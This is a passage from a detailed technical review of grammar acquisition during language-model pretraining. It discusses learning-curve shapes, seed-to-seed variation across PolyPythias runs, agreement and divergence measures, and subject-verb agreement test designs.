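They sorted the curves into nine shapes. They call the first four in the list below well-behaved and the other five ill-behaved.

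- *Power law*: a fast early rise, then a plateau
- *S-shaped*: no gain at first, then a steep rise, then a plateau
- *U-shaped*: a middling start, a dip, then a recovery to a steady level
- *Stable*: hardly any change from the first checkpoint on
- *Inverted U*: a rise to a peak, then a decline to a lower steady level
- *Reversed U*: a dip, then a steady level below the starting one
- *Reversed S*: a good start, then a rapid fall with no recovery
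- *Reversed power law*: a decline near the end of training
- *Oscillating*: accuracy keeps jumping between better and worse scores

"Well-behaved" describes only the shape of a learning curve. A model that scores 20% on a paradigm throughout training has a well-behaved curve because its accuracy is stable. Stable, high accuracy may not reflect grammatical knowledge either. On one paradigm, where the correct sentence has an ordinary pronoun and the wrong one has a reflexive, the models score almost perfectly from the start. In a large web corpus, "her" is about 27 times as common as "herself", so word frequency alone could produce this result.

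Bunzeck and Zarrieß assigned the shapes by eye. To help with this, they fitted a fifth-degree polynomial to each curve:

$$\hat a(t)=c_0+c_1t+c_2t^2+c_3t^3+c_4t^4+c_5t^5$$

Such a polynomial can change direction at most four times, so it smooths out the jitter between neighbouring checkpoints but keeps the broad dips and peaks. It represents plateaus poorly because it can't stay flat for long. Raters still have to use their judgement in borderline cases. For instance, whether they call a curve a U or a reversed U depends on how much of a recovery they consider complete.

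Only the stable label has a numerical rule. The standard deviation of accuracy across checkpoints must be below 0.02 according to the paper's text, but below 0.2 according to its table of shapes. The smaller number must be the intended one, because a curve with half its checkpoints at 50% and half at 85% would have a standard deviation of 0.175 and would count as stable under the larger one.

| Shape | Llama-type (268 curves) | Pythia (402 curves) |
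|---|---|---|
| Power law | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| S-shaped | 12.3% | 13.2% |
| U-shaped | 12.3% | 4.0% |
| Stable | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| Ill-behaved | 27.2% | 22.4% |

The Pythia column combines models that behave very differently. At 14 million parameters, 47.8% of the curves are S-shaped and none follow a power law. From 160 million parameters up, none are S-shaped, over half follow a power law, and 20–25% are stable. The family's average of 13% S-shaped curves implies about 31% for the 70-million-parameter model, so the average doesn't describe any of the models. Ill-behaved curves also become less common with size. They make up 25–40% of the curves in the Llama-type models and the two smallest Pythias, and 15–20% in the larger Pythias.

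The smallest Pythia model has about five times as many parameters as the smallest Llama-type model and trained on 30,000 times as much text, but it scored only one point higher. Its accuracy also began to rise sharply only after far more tokens. Bunzeck and Zarrieß suggest that this is because the BabyLM text is more varied and of higher quality. Another likely reason is the number of updates. The Llama-type models update their weights after every 16 sequences and the Pythia models after every 1,024, so a Pythia model receives far fewer updates for the same amount of text.

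### How checkpoint spacing affects the shape

Whether a curve looks S-shaped or like a power law depends partly on when measurement starts. The first 10% of a Pythia run covers about 30 billion tokens, so ten checkpoints in that stretch are on average 3 billion tokens apart. If a model starts improving after 100 million tokens and finishes within 2 billion, these checkpoints would mostly miss the flat beginning and the rise. The remaining points would look like a power law or a stable curve.

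A study with earlier checkpoints suggests that this does happen. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, tested Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters at 27 checkpoints each. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "I love", and compared the probabilities of a suitable word form ("books") and an unsuitable one ("book"). They put a full stop after both forms, because "book" could otherwise begin a grammatical phrase such as "book clubs".

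In the Pythia models, the probability of the suitable form was flat at first, began to rise before 100 million tokens (about step 48), and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens (roughly steps 480 to 4,800). This is an S shape on a logarithmic time axis, and it appears even at 12 billion parameters. The other study may therefore have found no S-shaped curves in the larger Pythias mostly because of how its checkpoints were spaced, although the two studies tested different things.

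At the plateau, the suitable form was about 30 to 35 times as probable as the other. The probability of "books" can rise simply because the model has learned that it is a common word, so the point where the probabilities of the two forms separate would be a better sign of learning the plural than the first rise. Each model size has only one run, so the shaded bands around the average curves presumably show variation between test cases and can't show how much the timing would change with another seed.

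The researchers also tested OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5.9 trillion tokens. It seems to go through the same phases, but its developers haven't released checkpoints from early enough in training to show when the first rise happens.

### Opposite movements in one average

Much of the earlier work reported one curve per phenomenon, averaged over its paradigms. Averaging is reasonable for argument structure and determiner-noun agreement, where Bunzeck and Zarrieß found that the paradigms' curves stay close together. In subject-verb agreement, binding (the rules for words like "himself") and filler-gap constructions, some paradigms improved while others got worse. In the smaller models, there were pairs of paradigms where one curve rose almost exactly as the other fell.

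BLiMP's filler-gap paradigms show how this can happen. They test whether a model has learned that a word like "who" at the start of a clause requires a gap, or empty position, later in the clause. In some pairs the clause has no gap, so "We know that the dog chased Ann" is grammatical and "We know who the dog chased Ann" is not. In others the clause has one, so "We know who the dog chased" is grammatical and "We know that the dog chased" is not.

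Suppose a model knows nothing about gaps and simply prefers "that" in a share $b$ of all pairs. It scores $b$ on the first kind and $1-b$ on the second, and its average is

$$\frac{b+(1-b)}{2}=0.5$$

whatever the value of $b$. The model could go from no preference to a very strong one without changing the average at all. The following figures are invented, and they add some real learning late in training:

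| Correct word | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| "that" | 55% | 90% | 92% |
| "who" | 45% | 12% | 60% |
| Average | 50% | 51% | 76% |

Between the early and middle checkpoints, the score in the first row rises by 35 points and the score in the second falls by 33, so their average rises by only one point. The first curve looks like a power law and the second is U-shaped, but their average is S-shaped. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that almost nothing changed until late in training.

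A preference of this kind is what Bunzeck and Zarrieß, following Choshen and colleagues, call an orthogonal feature, something a model learns that helps with some paradigms and hurts others. The early preference for plural verbs in Evanson and colleagues' runs had the same effect.

An average can also hide a decline in a single paradigm. BLiMP has seven paradigms for words like "ever", and all but one reached their best accuracy in the last few checkpoints. The exception tests whether a model gives "Only Sue has ever won" a higher probability than the ungrammatical "Even Sue has ever won", and its accuracy peaked in the first 10% of training. If six paradigms each gained 5 points and the seventh lost 30, the average would not change.

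### Construction or seed

Bunzeck and Zarrieß had only one run of each model, so an oddly shaped curve may come from a difficulty with the construction that would affect any run, or from that run's particular starting weights or text order.

We can tell these apart by checking whether the same shape recurs with other seeds. PolyPythias has ten runs at each of four sizes that Bunzeck and Zarrieß used (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), so the test needs no new training. It would involve classifying the curve for every paradigm in all ten runs at each size, ideally without knowing which run each curve came from, and counting how many of the ten curves for each paradigm are ill-behaved.

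If 20% of curves at some size were ill-behaved purely by chance in individual runs, a paradigm would have two ill-behaved curves out of ten on average, and the probability of eight or more would be about 1 in 13,000. Even one paradigm out of 67 with eight ill-behaved curves would therefore be strong evidence that the construction is responsible. If instead nearly every paradigm had one, two or three, the seed would be the better explanation. Some paradigms might fall in between, with five or six, say, which would suggest that the construction makes ill-behaved curves likely and the seed determines whether one occurs.

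Counts of matching labels would need a correction for chance, as in Fleiss's kappa, because labels drawn at random in the Pythia proportions from the table above would match about 30% of the time. The positions of the dips would also be worth comparing, since each run trains on text in a different order.

There is already some evidence that constructions are partly responsible. Bunzeck and Zarrieß report that Choshen and colleagues found paradigms in syntax and morphology on which models got worse during training, consistently across different starting weights. In Bunzeck and Zarrieß's own data, changes from one checkpoint to the next were more alike for the same phenomenon in different models than for different phenomena in the same model. Phenomena with erratic curves in the small models were often erratic in the larger ones too. These similarities are at the level of whole phenomena, though,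 so they don't show that the curve for any particular paradigm has a reproducible shape.

There is also direct evidence that seeds matter for some constructions. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) tested finished models on what they call paired-focus constructions ("let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind"). Two of the models were MultiBERTs that differ only in their seed. On the tests of grammatical form, their scores were within two percentage points of each other for "let alone" and "much less", but one scored 83.9% on "never mind" and the other 67.9%.

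### Rare constructions and small tests

The main aim of Scivetti and colleagues was to compare when models learn the form and the meaning of these expressions. For form, they used changes that are possible with "and" but not with "let alone". One of them removes the negation, giving "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". For meaning, they took a context $C$ such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" and measured how much more surprising it is to read next that lifting the tiny rock is *harder* than lifting the huge one, rather than *easier*:

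$$\Delta=S(\text{harder}\mid C)-S(\text{easier}\mid C)$$

General knowledge of rocks would lead a model to prefer "easier", so the researchers computed $\Delta$ again with "or" in place of "let alone" and counted an item as correct only if $\Delta$ was larger with "let alone". They also included items in which "let alone" supports the implausible statement.

The study followed three models through training: Pythia-12B at 19 checkpoints, and two models from the Ettin family at their first 50 checkpoints, which are 8 to 9 billion tokens apart. Pythia-12B's score on form peaked early. Its score on meaning rose above chance only after BLiMP accuracy had levelled off, and finished at 96.5%. From one checkpoint to the next, gains in meaning were almost uncorrelated with gains in form, but moderately correlated (0.48) with gains on a test of physical relations between objects. The form and meaning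 tests differ in several ways, however, so the gap between their scores may partly reflect how hard each test is.

The Ettin curves for meaning were much noisier, with large peaks and dips. Early on, the scores for plausible statements sometimes jumped while those for implausible ones didn't, which suggests that the models were relying on general knowledge. The two Ettin models, with 400 million and 1 billion parameters, are much smaller than Pythia-12B, which may be why their scores were less steady. But they also had more than twice as many checkpoints, so dips were more likely to show up.

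Single runs also make it hard to compare model sizes. Among the finished Pythia models, the one with 1 billion parameters scored 71.3% on meaning, while the one with 1.4 billion scored 56.9%. The 2.8-billion model also beat the 6.9-billion one, 86.7% to 82.3%. The models' designs may contribute to these reversals, but given the difference between the two MultiBERTs, the seed is an obvious possible cause.

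A study of parsing shows that learning curves can also be unstable because the test is small. In *Probing the Dynamics of Syntactic Ability Acquisition Throughout LLM Pretraining*, Matsuda and Asahara tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 in 33 languages at 24 stages of its training. At each stage, they kept the model's weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, to make the model write out a grammatical analysis of each sentence, stating which word every word depends on and in what role.

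After 1,000 to 2,000 steps (4 to 8 billion tokens), the model's output included over 90% of the words in every language. Low scores before that may only mean that the model couldn't follow the format. By the end of training, it got both the link and the role right for more than 80% of words in 29 of the languages, although its training text was almost entirely English. In English, it learned to identify the main predicate, subjects, adverbs and adjectives first, then objects, then most kinds of subordinate clause.

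Two roles had unstable curves in almost all of the 33 languages: indirect objects ("her" in "gave her a book") in 30, and clauses that serve as subjects ("what she said" in "what she said surprised us") in 29. Matsuda and Asahara attribute this to a mix of scarce data, inconsistent labelling and real difficulty.

Scarcity seems to explain most of the instability for indirect objects. Nine of the 33 test sets contain none, so they can't produce a meaningful curve. The three languages with stable curves, Russian, Latvian and Bulgarian, are among the four with the most indirect objects in their test sets (1,425, 874 and 336). The fourth, Polish, has 673 but an unstable curve. Scarcity is a weaker explanation for clausal subjects in general. The English test set has only 25, so one changed answer changes recall by four percentage points, but the Czech curve is unstable despite 680 examples. Training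 a new adapter just once at each stage also adds noise unrelated to the original model's training.

### Three seeds in 96 artificial languages

Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, measured disagreement between seeds in a study of action nominals, noun phrases that describe events, such as "John's destruction of the city". They generated 96 artificial languages that express the same content with different word orders, case endings and ways of forming these phrases. For each language, they trained three copies of GPT-2 small with different starting weights and text order. They tested the finished models on 34 phenomena, with 100 minimal pairs each. This gives three accuracies for each of 3,264 combinations of language and phenomenon, with an overall average of 88.4%.

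To compare the seeds, they first converted each run's accuracy $a_s$, in per cent, into a learning score $L_s$ between 0 and 1. The conversion uses the softplus function, $\ln(1+e^x)$, which is nearly flat for negative $x$ and nearly a straight line for positive $x$:

$$L_s=\frac{\mathrm{softplus}\left(\frac{a_s-50}{\tau}\right)-c_0}{c_1-c_0},\qquad D=\max_s L_s-\min_s L_s$$

The constants $c_0$ and $c_1$ fix the ends of the scale, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the curve bends around 50%. The disagreement $D$ is the gap between the best and worst of the three seeds. With this bend, a gap between 20% and 30% adds little to $D$, since neither model has learned the rule, while a gap between 80% and 90% counts almost fully. If the scale runs from 0 at 0% accuracy to 1 at 100%, one percentage point of accuracy adds at most 0.02 to $D$.

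| Disagreement across conditions | $D$ | Smallest accuracy gap it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.020 | 1 point |
| Mean | 0.061 | 3 points |
| 90th percentile | 0.160 | 8 points |

In a typical condition, the three seeds differ by about one test item in a hundred. The mean is three times the median because a minority of conditions have much larger gaps. The half of conditions with the least disagreement contributes at most 0.010 to the mean of 0.061. In about 326 conditions, a tenth of the total, $D$ is at least 0.160, so the best and worst seeds are at least eight percentage points apart.

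The low median is partly a ceiling effect. Several phenomena, including basic word order, have an average accuracy of 100.0%, which leaves no room for variation between seeds. The median therefore doesn't show that accuracy is similar across seeds on harder constructions.

Some of the large gaps are probably due to chance rather than real differences in what the runs learned. If three equally good models each got 75% of such pairs right in the long run and made their mistakes independently, their best and worst scores on a test of 100 pairs would differ by about seven points on average. Real runs tend to fail on the same items, which makes chance gaps smaller, but much of the disagreement in some conditions near the 90th percentile may still come from the short tests. On the other hand, three runs will usually miss the extremes that ten would show.

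Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld scored only the final checkpoints, after 70,000 steps. Their results therefore can't show whether a seed that scored much lower than the other two was about to catch up, had learned the rule and lost it, or had never begun to learn it.

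## Fifty Pythia runs: how much the seed changes

Unlike the study of artificial languages, PolyPythias has checkpoints from the whole of training for many seeds, with ten runs at each of five model sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues found that runs of the same size mostly follow similar paths, with accuracy rising at about the same time and to about the same final level. But two of the fifty runs went badly wrong, and even runs that trained normally often give different answers to the same question.

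### When accuracy starts to rise

Van der Wal and colleagues tested the runs at 27 checkpoints on eight standard benchmarks. Four were too hard for models this small, and every size stayed near chance. The other four cover easy science questions, physical common sense and predicting the last word of a passage. On these, accuracy improved mainly after step 1,000 for all sizes and seeds.

That date is approximate because the tested checkpoints go from step 1,000 to 3,000 and then to 13,000. As with the gap between steps 512 and 1,000, gains made at different times within an interval would show up at the same checkpoint. The results therefore rule out very large differences in timing between seeds, but not differences of about a factor of two.

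The only grammar test in this part of the study was BLiMP's gender agreement paradigm, which has pairs like "Mary hurt herself" and "Mary hurt himself". The models began to learn it earlier, between steps 100 and 1,000 (roughly 0.2 to 2 billion tokens). Van der Wal and colleagues still describe performance as low around step 1,000, so most of the gain must have come later.

Over the same steps, the models developed a strong preference for male words in a separate test of gender bias. This makes the agreement curve harder to interpret, because a preference for "himself" would cancel out in the overall score if half the subjects are male, just as a preference for "that" over "who" does in the filler-gap average. Separate curves for male and female subjects would show whether the models preferred "himself".

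The published curves show the median of the ten runs at each model size and a band covering the middle half. They describe a typical run well but leave out two or three runs at each end, so a size with two failed runs can look as stable as a size with none.

### Later declines in small models

Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, benchmark accuracy fell at every size except 410 million parameters, and it fell most in the smallest models. At every size where accuracy fell, it did so in the typical run, so one unusual seed can't explain the drop.

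Van der Wal and colleagues connect the decline to an effect that earlier work calls saturation. At each position in a text, a model summarises the context as a list of numbers, then multiplies that list by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The list has 1,024 numbers in the 410-million-parameter model but only 128 in the 14-million one, which limits the patterns of scores the small model can produce across tens of thousands of tokens. This limit can make the small models' internal representations degenerate late in training. The explanation fits the pattern across sizes, but the PolyPythias study didn't test it directly.

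Some late declines may also depend on where researchers look inside the model. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, measured how well Pythia models distinguish the senses of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Performance jumped at steps 1,000 and 2,000. In the smallest model, performance at the layer that was best at the end of training then dipped between steps 5,000 and 50,000. The curve was somewhat smoother when they used the best layer at each checkpoint instead, so part of the dip may have come from information moving between layers.

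### Syntactic information inside the models

A model's internal states may contain grammatical information before its answers reflect it. To look for this information, van der Wal and colleagues trained a *probe* at each checkpoint. A probe is a simple classifier, which here predicts a label for each token from the model's internal states. Of their seven labelling tasks, the two closest to grammar were part of speech (51 categories, such as noun and verb) and dependency relations, such as whether a word is the subject or object of a verb.

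Probes can mislead, because a flexible enough classifier can learn labels even from the states of an untrained model. The researchers therefore penalised complicated probes by minimising

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\left[-\sum_i\log P_\theta(y_i\mid h_i)\right]+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $h_i$ is the model's state for token $i$, combined over its layers, and $y_i$ is the correct label. The first term is the probe's prediction error. The second measures how far the distribution $p$ over the probe's weights has moved from a simple starting distribution $q$. Their sum is the length of a code that would transmit the labels to someone who already has the states. A shorter code means the labels are easier to extract. Dividing by the code length at step 0 shows how much training has helped.

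The syntactic probes started to improve around step 1,000, improved quickly until about step 10,000, and then mostly levelled off. Larger models gave higher probe accuracy, but the final code-length ratios for syntactic tasks were similar at all five sizes. On semantic tasks, the models above 100 million parameters did better than the smaller ones by 5 to 10 percentage points.

The probe scores of models of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.99. The calculation pools all seven tasks and all checkpoints, so this figure doesn't establish that the models improve at the same time. If some tasks are easier than others at every size, and scores on all tasks rise during training, the correlation will be high even when one size improves somewhat later than another.

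### Two failed runs

Both failures happened at 410 million parameters, in seeds 3 and 4. Van der Wal and colleagues found them by looking for runs whose final accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their model size. These were also the only runs with *loss spikes*, sudden jumps in prediction error during training.

The two-standard-deviation rule is weak with so few runs. At most one run in ten can be more than two standard deviations below the mean on a given task, because a second run that low would increase the standard deviation. The rule could therefore miss two equally bad runs. The loss spikes are better evidence that something went wrong, since they don't depend on the results of the other eight runs.

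Two failures are weak evidence that larger models are less stable. If two failures occurred at random among the fifty runs, both would be in models of the same size about 18% of the time.

Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for early signs of failure in the weights. They summarised each checkpoint with 14 statistics, such as the variance of the weights, and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states. With five states, every healthy run passed through them in the same order. Seeds 3 and 4 departed from this pattern long before their accuracy dropped. They entered the third state too early, skipped the fourth, and later fell back to an earlier state.

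A simple regression could then predict the final accuracy of the 410-million-parameter runs from the number of checkpoints spent in each state, explaining 99% of the variance. I would discount this figure because one extreme run accounts for most of the variance. The reported value for seed 4 is −2.80, compared with −0.57 for seed 3 and 0.29 to 0.49 for the other eight. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to give a reliable prediction, which is too late to save much computation.

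The weight statistics suggest that timing can vary even among runs that didn't fail. At 160 million parameters, all ten runs left the first state at step 2,000. At 410 million, excluding the two failed runs, the average exit was at step 18,000, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues don't explain this variation. But a change of state in the weights needn't coincide with a change in grammatical accuracy.

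### How often two runs give the same answer

Two runs can have the same accuracy and still get different items right. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the agreement between runs, called *inter-seed agreement*, with Cohen's kappa. Like Fleiss's kappa, it corrects for chance, but it compares two sets of answers at a time. They compared each run with the seed 0 run of the same model size. On the science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until the end of training.

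To see what 0.5 means, suppose two runs each get 80% of minimal pairs right, and we compute kappa on right versus wrong answers. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on $0.8\times0.8=64\%$ of pairs and both wrong on $0.2\times0.2=4\%$, so they would agree on 68% by chance. A kappa of 0.5 means that they achieve half of the remaining possible agreement:

$$0.68+0.5\,(1-0.68)=0.84$$

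The two runs have identical accuracies but still differ on 16% of pairs. In a BLiMP paradigm with 1,000 pairs, that is 160 pairs, with each run right on 80 that the other gets wrong. A plot of accuracy would not show this difference.

More generally, if both runs have accuracy $a$, the share of pairs on which they differ is $2a(1-a)(1-\kappa)$. The same kappa therefore means different things at different levels of accuracy:

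| Accuracy of both runs | Agreement by chance | Pairs that differ if kappa is 0.7 | Pairs that differ if kappa is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 15% | 25% |
| 60% | 52% | 14% | 24% |
| 80% | 68% | 10% | 16% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 3% | 5% |

Kappa can fall from 0.7 to 0.5 even while two runs differ on fewer answers, if accuracy rises from 60% to 95%. On the science questions, however, the runs did give fewer identical answers later in training. Van der Wal and colleagues computed kappa there on the options chosen, and if the four options are chosen equally often, chance agreement is 25% whatever the accuracy. Two runs then choose the same option 77.5% of the time at a kappa of 0.7, and 62.5% of the time at 0.5.

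Agreement between runs peaked when the models had barely begun to answer correctly, which seems odd. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the runs were choosing the same wrong answers at that stage. This would make sense if they mostly favoured options made of common words, since every seed learns word frequencies early. Another measure, the kappa between a run's answers at a given checkpoint and its own final answers, fits this explanation. It was only about 0.5 at step 1,000, so a run's answers at that step agreed more with the other runs' answers at the same step than with its own final answers.

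None of these kappas are for grammar tasks. Choshen and colleagues found a kappa of 0.83 on BLiMP pairs between models of two sizes, which suggests that agreement on grammar may be higher, though they used different models and a different version of kappa.

Seed 0 may also have been trained on different text at the two smallest sizes. The paper says that all runs used the standard version of the Pile. But an unsigned web note, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, traces the archived evaluations of seed 0 at 14 and 31 million parameters to models trained on the deduplicated Pile, from which repeated documents had been removed. The online list of models from van der Wal and colleagues is consistent with this, since it has a model labelled "deduped" where seed 0 should be at both sizes. If so, every comparison with seed 0 at those sizes involves different training text as well as a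 different seed, which probably lowers the agreement somewhat. The three larger sizes don't have this problem.

### Four phases of convergence

Kappa uses only the answer a model prefers and ignores how strongly it prefers it. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities instead. Their measure is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. They define the *convergence* of two runs in a context $c$ as the negative expected divergence:

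$$\mathrm{conv}(c)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\left[-\sum_{w}p_\theta(w\mid c)\log\frac{p_\theta(w\mid c)}{p_{\theta'}(w\mid c)}\right]$$

The sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are two runs that differ only in their seed. The highest possible value is zero, and more negative values mean the runs are less alike. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this value over 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not trained on. They used 19 checkpoints and five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each model size.

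They found four phases:

| Phase | Steps | Similarity between runs | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Nearly the same probability for every token |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises steeply | Tokens in proportion to their frequency |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls steeply | Tokens that depend increasingly on context |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onwards | Rises slowly, mainly in larger models | Tokens that depend on longer contexts |

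The runs were most alike when they had all learned how common each word is. This is easy to learn and has only one right answer, so the seed made little difference. The runs diverged once the models started to use context, because they can do so in many different ways. Runs of the larger models later became similar again more quickly. Runs of the smallest models hardly became more similar, and were about as different at the end of training as at the start.

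The timing of the turning point depends on the measure. Agreement on benchmark answers peaked around step 1,000, when the probabilities had already been diverging for hundreds of steps. These results are compatible because two runs can assign increasingly different probabilities to an answer while both still rank it highest.

The first three phases coincide almost exactly with the learning-rate warm-up. Pythia's training starts with very small updates, which grow until around step 2,000, when the sharp divergence ends. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that the warm-up may have affected the pattern. It can't explain the whole pattern, since the three smallest models share the same learning rates but differ in how much they converge. Training the same models with a longer or shorter warm-up would show whether the phase boundaries move.

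The sample also included one of the failed runs, seed 3 at 410 million parameters. Four of the ten possible pairs among the five runs include it. This should make the largest models look less alike than successful runs would, so the finding that larger models reconverge more probably still holds.

Runs with different seeds ended up much more alike on frequent tokens and function words (such as "the", "of" and "would") than on rare tokens, nouns, adjectives and verbs. They finished further apart on rare tokens than they had been before training. In the largest model, the runs converged more on third-person singular, past-tense and base verb forms than on participles like "walking" and "eaten". This is relevant to agreement, where a model often chooses between a base form and a third-person form. But there were fewer than 5,000 tokens in total, so some of these categories must have been small.

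### The same measure on BLiMP

Fehlauer and colleagues repeated the analysis on BLiMP by considering only the two sentences in each pair. The probability of the grammatical sentence then becomes

$$\hat p=\frac{P(\text{grammatical})}{P(\text{grammatical})+P(\text{ungrammatical})}$$

In the worked example about the cats and Tim, the grammatical sentence was about 3.2 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, so $\hat p$ is about 0.76. The researchers computed the KL divergence between runs from these two-way probabilities. It broadly followed the same four phases, so the divergence between runs appears in choices between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as well as in which noun or verb a model expects next in ordinary text.

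This doesn't measure how often the runs disagree about which sentence is better. If one run gives $\hat p=0.76$ and another gives 0.95, both get the pair right, but the divergence is about 0.21. If the values are 0.52 and 0.48, one run gets the pair right and the other gets it wrong, but the divergence is only 0.003. Runs could therefore diverge on BLiMP while giving the same answers, just because some become confident faster. To find out whether this happened, we would need kappa on the same pairs at the same checkpoints.

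### Improving while growing less alike

The models' average prediction error kept falling throughout all four phases. The runs can move away from each other even as each gets closer to the true distribution of text, because they can differ from it in different ways.

Suppose that after "The dog chased the", the next word is "cat" 60% of the time, "ball" 20% and "car" 20%. The numbers are invented. Early in training, two runs know only that the three words are about equally common. Later, both have learned that "cat" is the most likely, but each has a different mistaken preference between the other two:

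| | cat | ball | car | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Both runs, early | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.148 |
| Run A, later | 55% | 30% | 15% | 0.029 |
| Run B, later | 55% | 15% | 30% | 0.029 |

Each run's divergence from the truth falls by about four fifths, while the divergence between the two runs rises from 0 to 0.104. If both runs later learned the correct probabilities for "ball" and "car", the divergence between them would return to 0. The larger models seem to do roughly this in the fourth phase, while the smaller ones keep more of their individual errors.

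Runs can be very similar early in training without having learned any grammar, and can become less similar while all of them are learning it. A study that used similarity between seeds as a sign of learning would therefore get steps 256 to 2,000 backwards.

### Preferences between dative constructions

Grammar often allows more than one correct option. English speakers can say "I gave him the ball" or "I gave the ball to him", and their preference depends on factors like the length of each phrase and what has already come up in the conversation. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes how strongly Pythia models prefer one of these dative constructions, and how well the preferences correlate between seeds.

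The correlation was almost zero at first. It rose sharply after about 0.5 to 1 billion tokens (steps 240 to 480), earlier in larger models, then dipped for a while and later recovered in the larger models. Larger models also ended up more similar across seeds than smaller ones.

The rise, dip and recovery look much like Fehlauer and colleagues' last three phases. The start looks different because the measure is different. Untrained models give almost equal probabilities to all tokens, so the KL divergence between models is fairly small. But the tiny differences between token probabilities are random, so the correlation between models is near zero. Fehlauer and colleagues chose KL divergence partly for this reason.

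Trott reports similar patterns for several other behaviours, so the dative result is less likely to be a quirk of one construction. The source is a blog post that gives few details of the test sentences. It compares the seeds with each other rather than with people, and all the runs could end up with a preference that human speakers don't share.

### Starting weights or text order

The seed changes both the starting weights and the batches of text, so either could account for the differences between PolyPythias runs. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, the shuffled text for each seed from 0 to 9 has its own index file. Trott, among others, wrongly says that the seeds share the same data in the same order.

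However, six extra runs, all at 160 million parameters, vary the starting weights and the text order separately. Three "weight-seed" runs change only the starting weights of seed 0, and three "data-seed" runs change only its text order. The PolyPythias paper reports results only for the runs in which both change. The extra runs are easy to miss, and the unsigned note that identified the problem with seed 0 wrongly says that no public runs separate weights from order.

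A comparison of this kind does exist for overall prediction error. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens of web text, repeated 16 times. They trained five models with both sources of randomness, five with only the starting weights changing and five with only the text order changing, then measured how much the final loss varied:

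| What changed between runs | Standard deviation of final loss |
|---|---|
| Starting weights and text order | 0.0082 |
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 |
| Text order only | 0.0072 |

These are small differences. A change of 0.0082 in loss changes perplexity by about 0.8%. What stands out is that changing either source alone produced nearly as much variation as changing both. If the two had independent effects that simply added up, the combined standard deviation would be

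$$\sqrt{0.0076^2+0.0072^2}\approx0.0105$$

The observed figure is lower, which Kim and colleagues see as support for earlier findings that a small disturbance is enough to cause most of the variation. On this view, training amplifies any initial difference between two runs, so its source hardly matters.

That may be right, but five runs are too few to establish that weights matter more than order, or that their effects don't add up. If final losses are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the first standard deviation runs from about 0.005 to 0.024, which includes 0.0105 and the other two values.

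Kim and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing. They averaged the outputs of several models, which helps only if the models make different errors. Varying only the text order or only the starting weights gave most of the benefit of varying both, and text order helped slightly more. So models trained on the same text in the same order, but from different starting weights, still made substantially different errors.

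These results may not carry over to Pythia. Kim and colleagues reordered fixed passages and trained each model on all of them 16 times. In Pythia, a new seed changes how the text is cut into passages, and each model trains on the corpus only about once. The order might matter more when each passage appears only once. The final loss also can't show whether a different order changes the step at which a model learns a construction.

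There is some evidence that the timing of sudden changes doesn't depend mainly on particular stretches of text. Chang and colleagues found that the loss on individual tokens often rises or falls suddenly, and that these changes are surprisingly consistent across their five GPT-2 runs. The runs used different text orders, so a passage that appeared at one moment in training can't explain a change that all five share.

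The six extra Pythia runs would allow a more direct test of what affects the timing of grammar learning. The three weight-seed runs and seed 0 all used the same text in the same order. If accuracy on some paradigm jumped at the same step in all four but at different steps in the data-seed runs, the text order would be the likely cause. If it jumped at different steps among those four, the starting weights must affect the timing too. With only four runs in each group, this test could detect a large effect on timing, but probably not a difference of a few hundred steps.

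## Subject-verb agreement in ten runs per model size

An agreement score can rise because a model has learned the rule, or because it has replaced one wrong rule with another that fails less often. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) used the fifty PolyPythias runs to distinguish these cases, plotting accuracy separately for each sentence type. The models first chose whichever verb form is more common, then began to match the verb to the nearest noun, and only later improved on every sentence type, but averaging accuracy across the types hides most of this progression.

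### Six types of sentence

Some of the test sentences come from BIG-bench and have verbs such as "know" and "admire". The others come from a 1992 psychology experiment by Bock and Cutting and use only "is" and "are". Michaelov and Arnett also made simple sentences from the second group by deleting the prepositional phrases. In the table, a noun between the subject and the verb counts as an attractor even if it has the same number as the subject. The last two columns each show what a model would get right by following a different simple rule.

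| Subject and attractor | Example | Always choose "is" | Match the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, none | The key is | right | right |
| Plural, none | The keys are | wrong | right |
| Singular, singular | The key to the cabinet is | right | right |
| Singular, plural | The key to the cabinets is | right | wrong |
| Plural, plural | The keys to the cabinets are | wrong | right |
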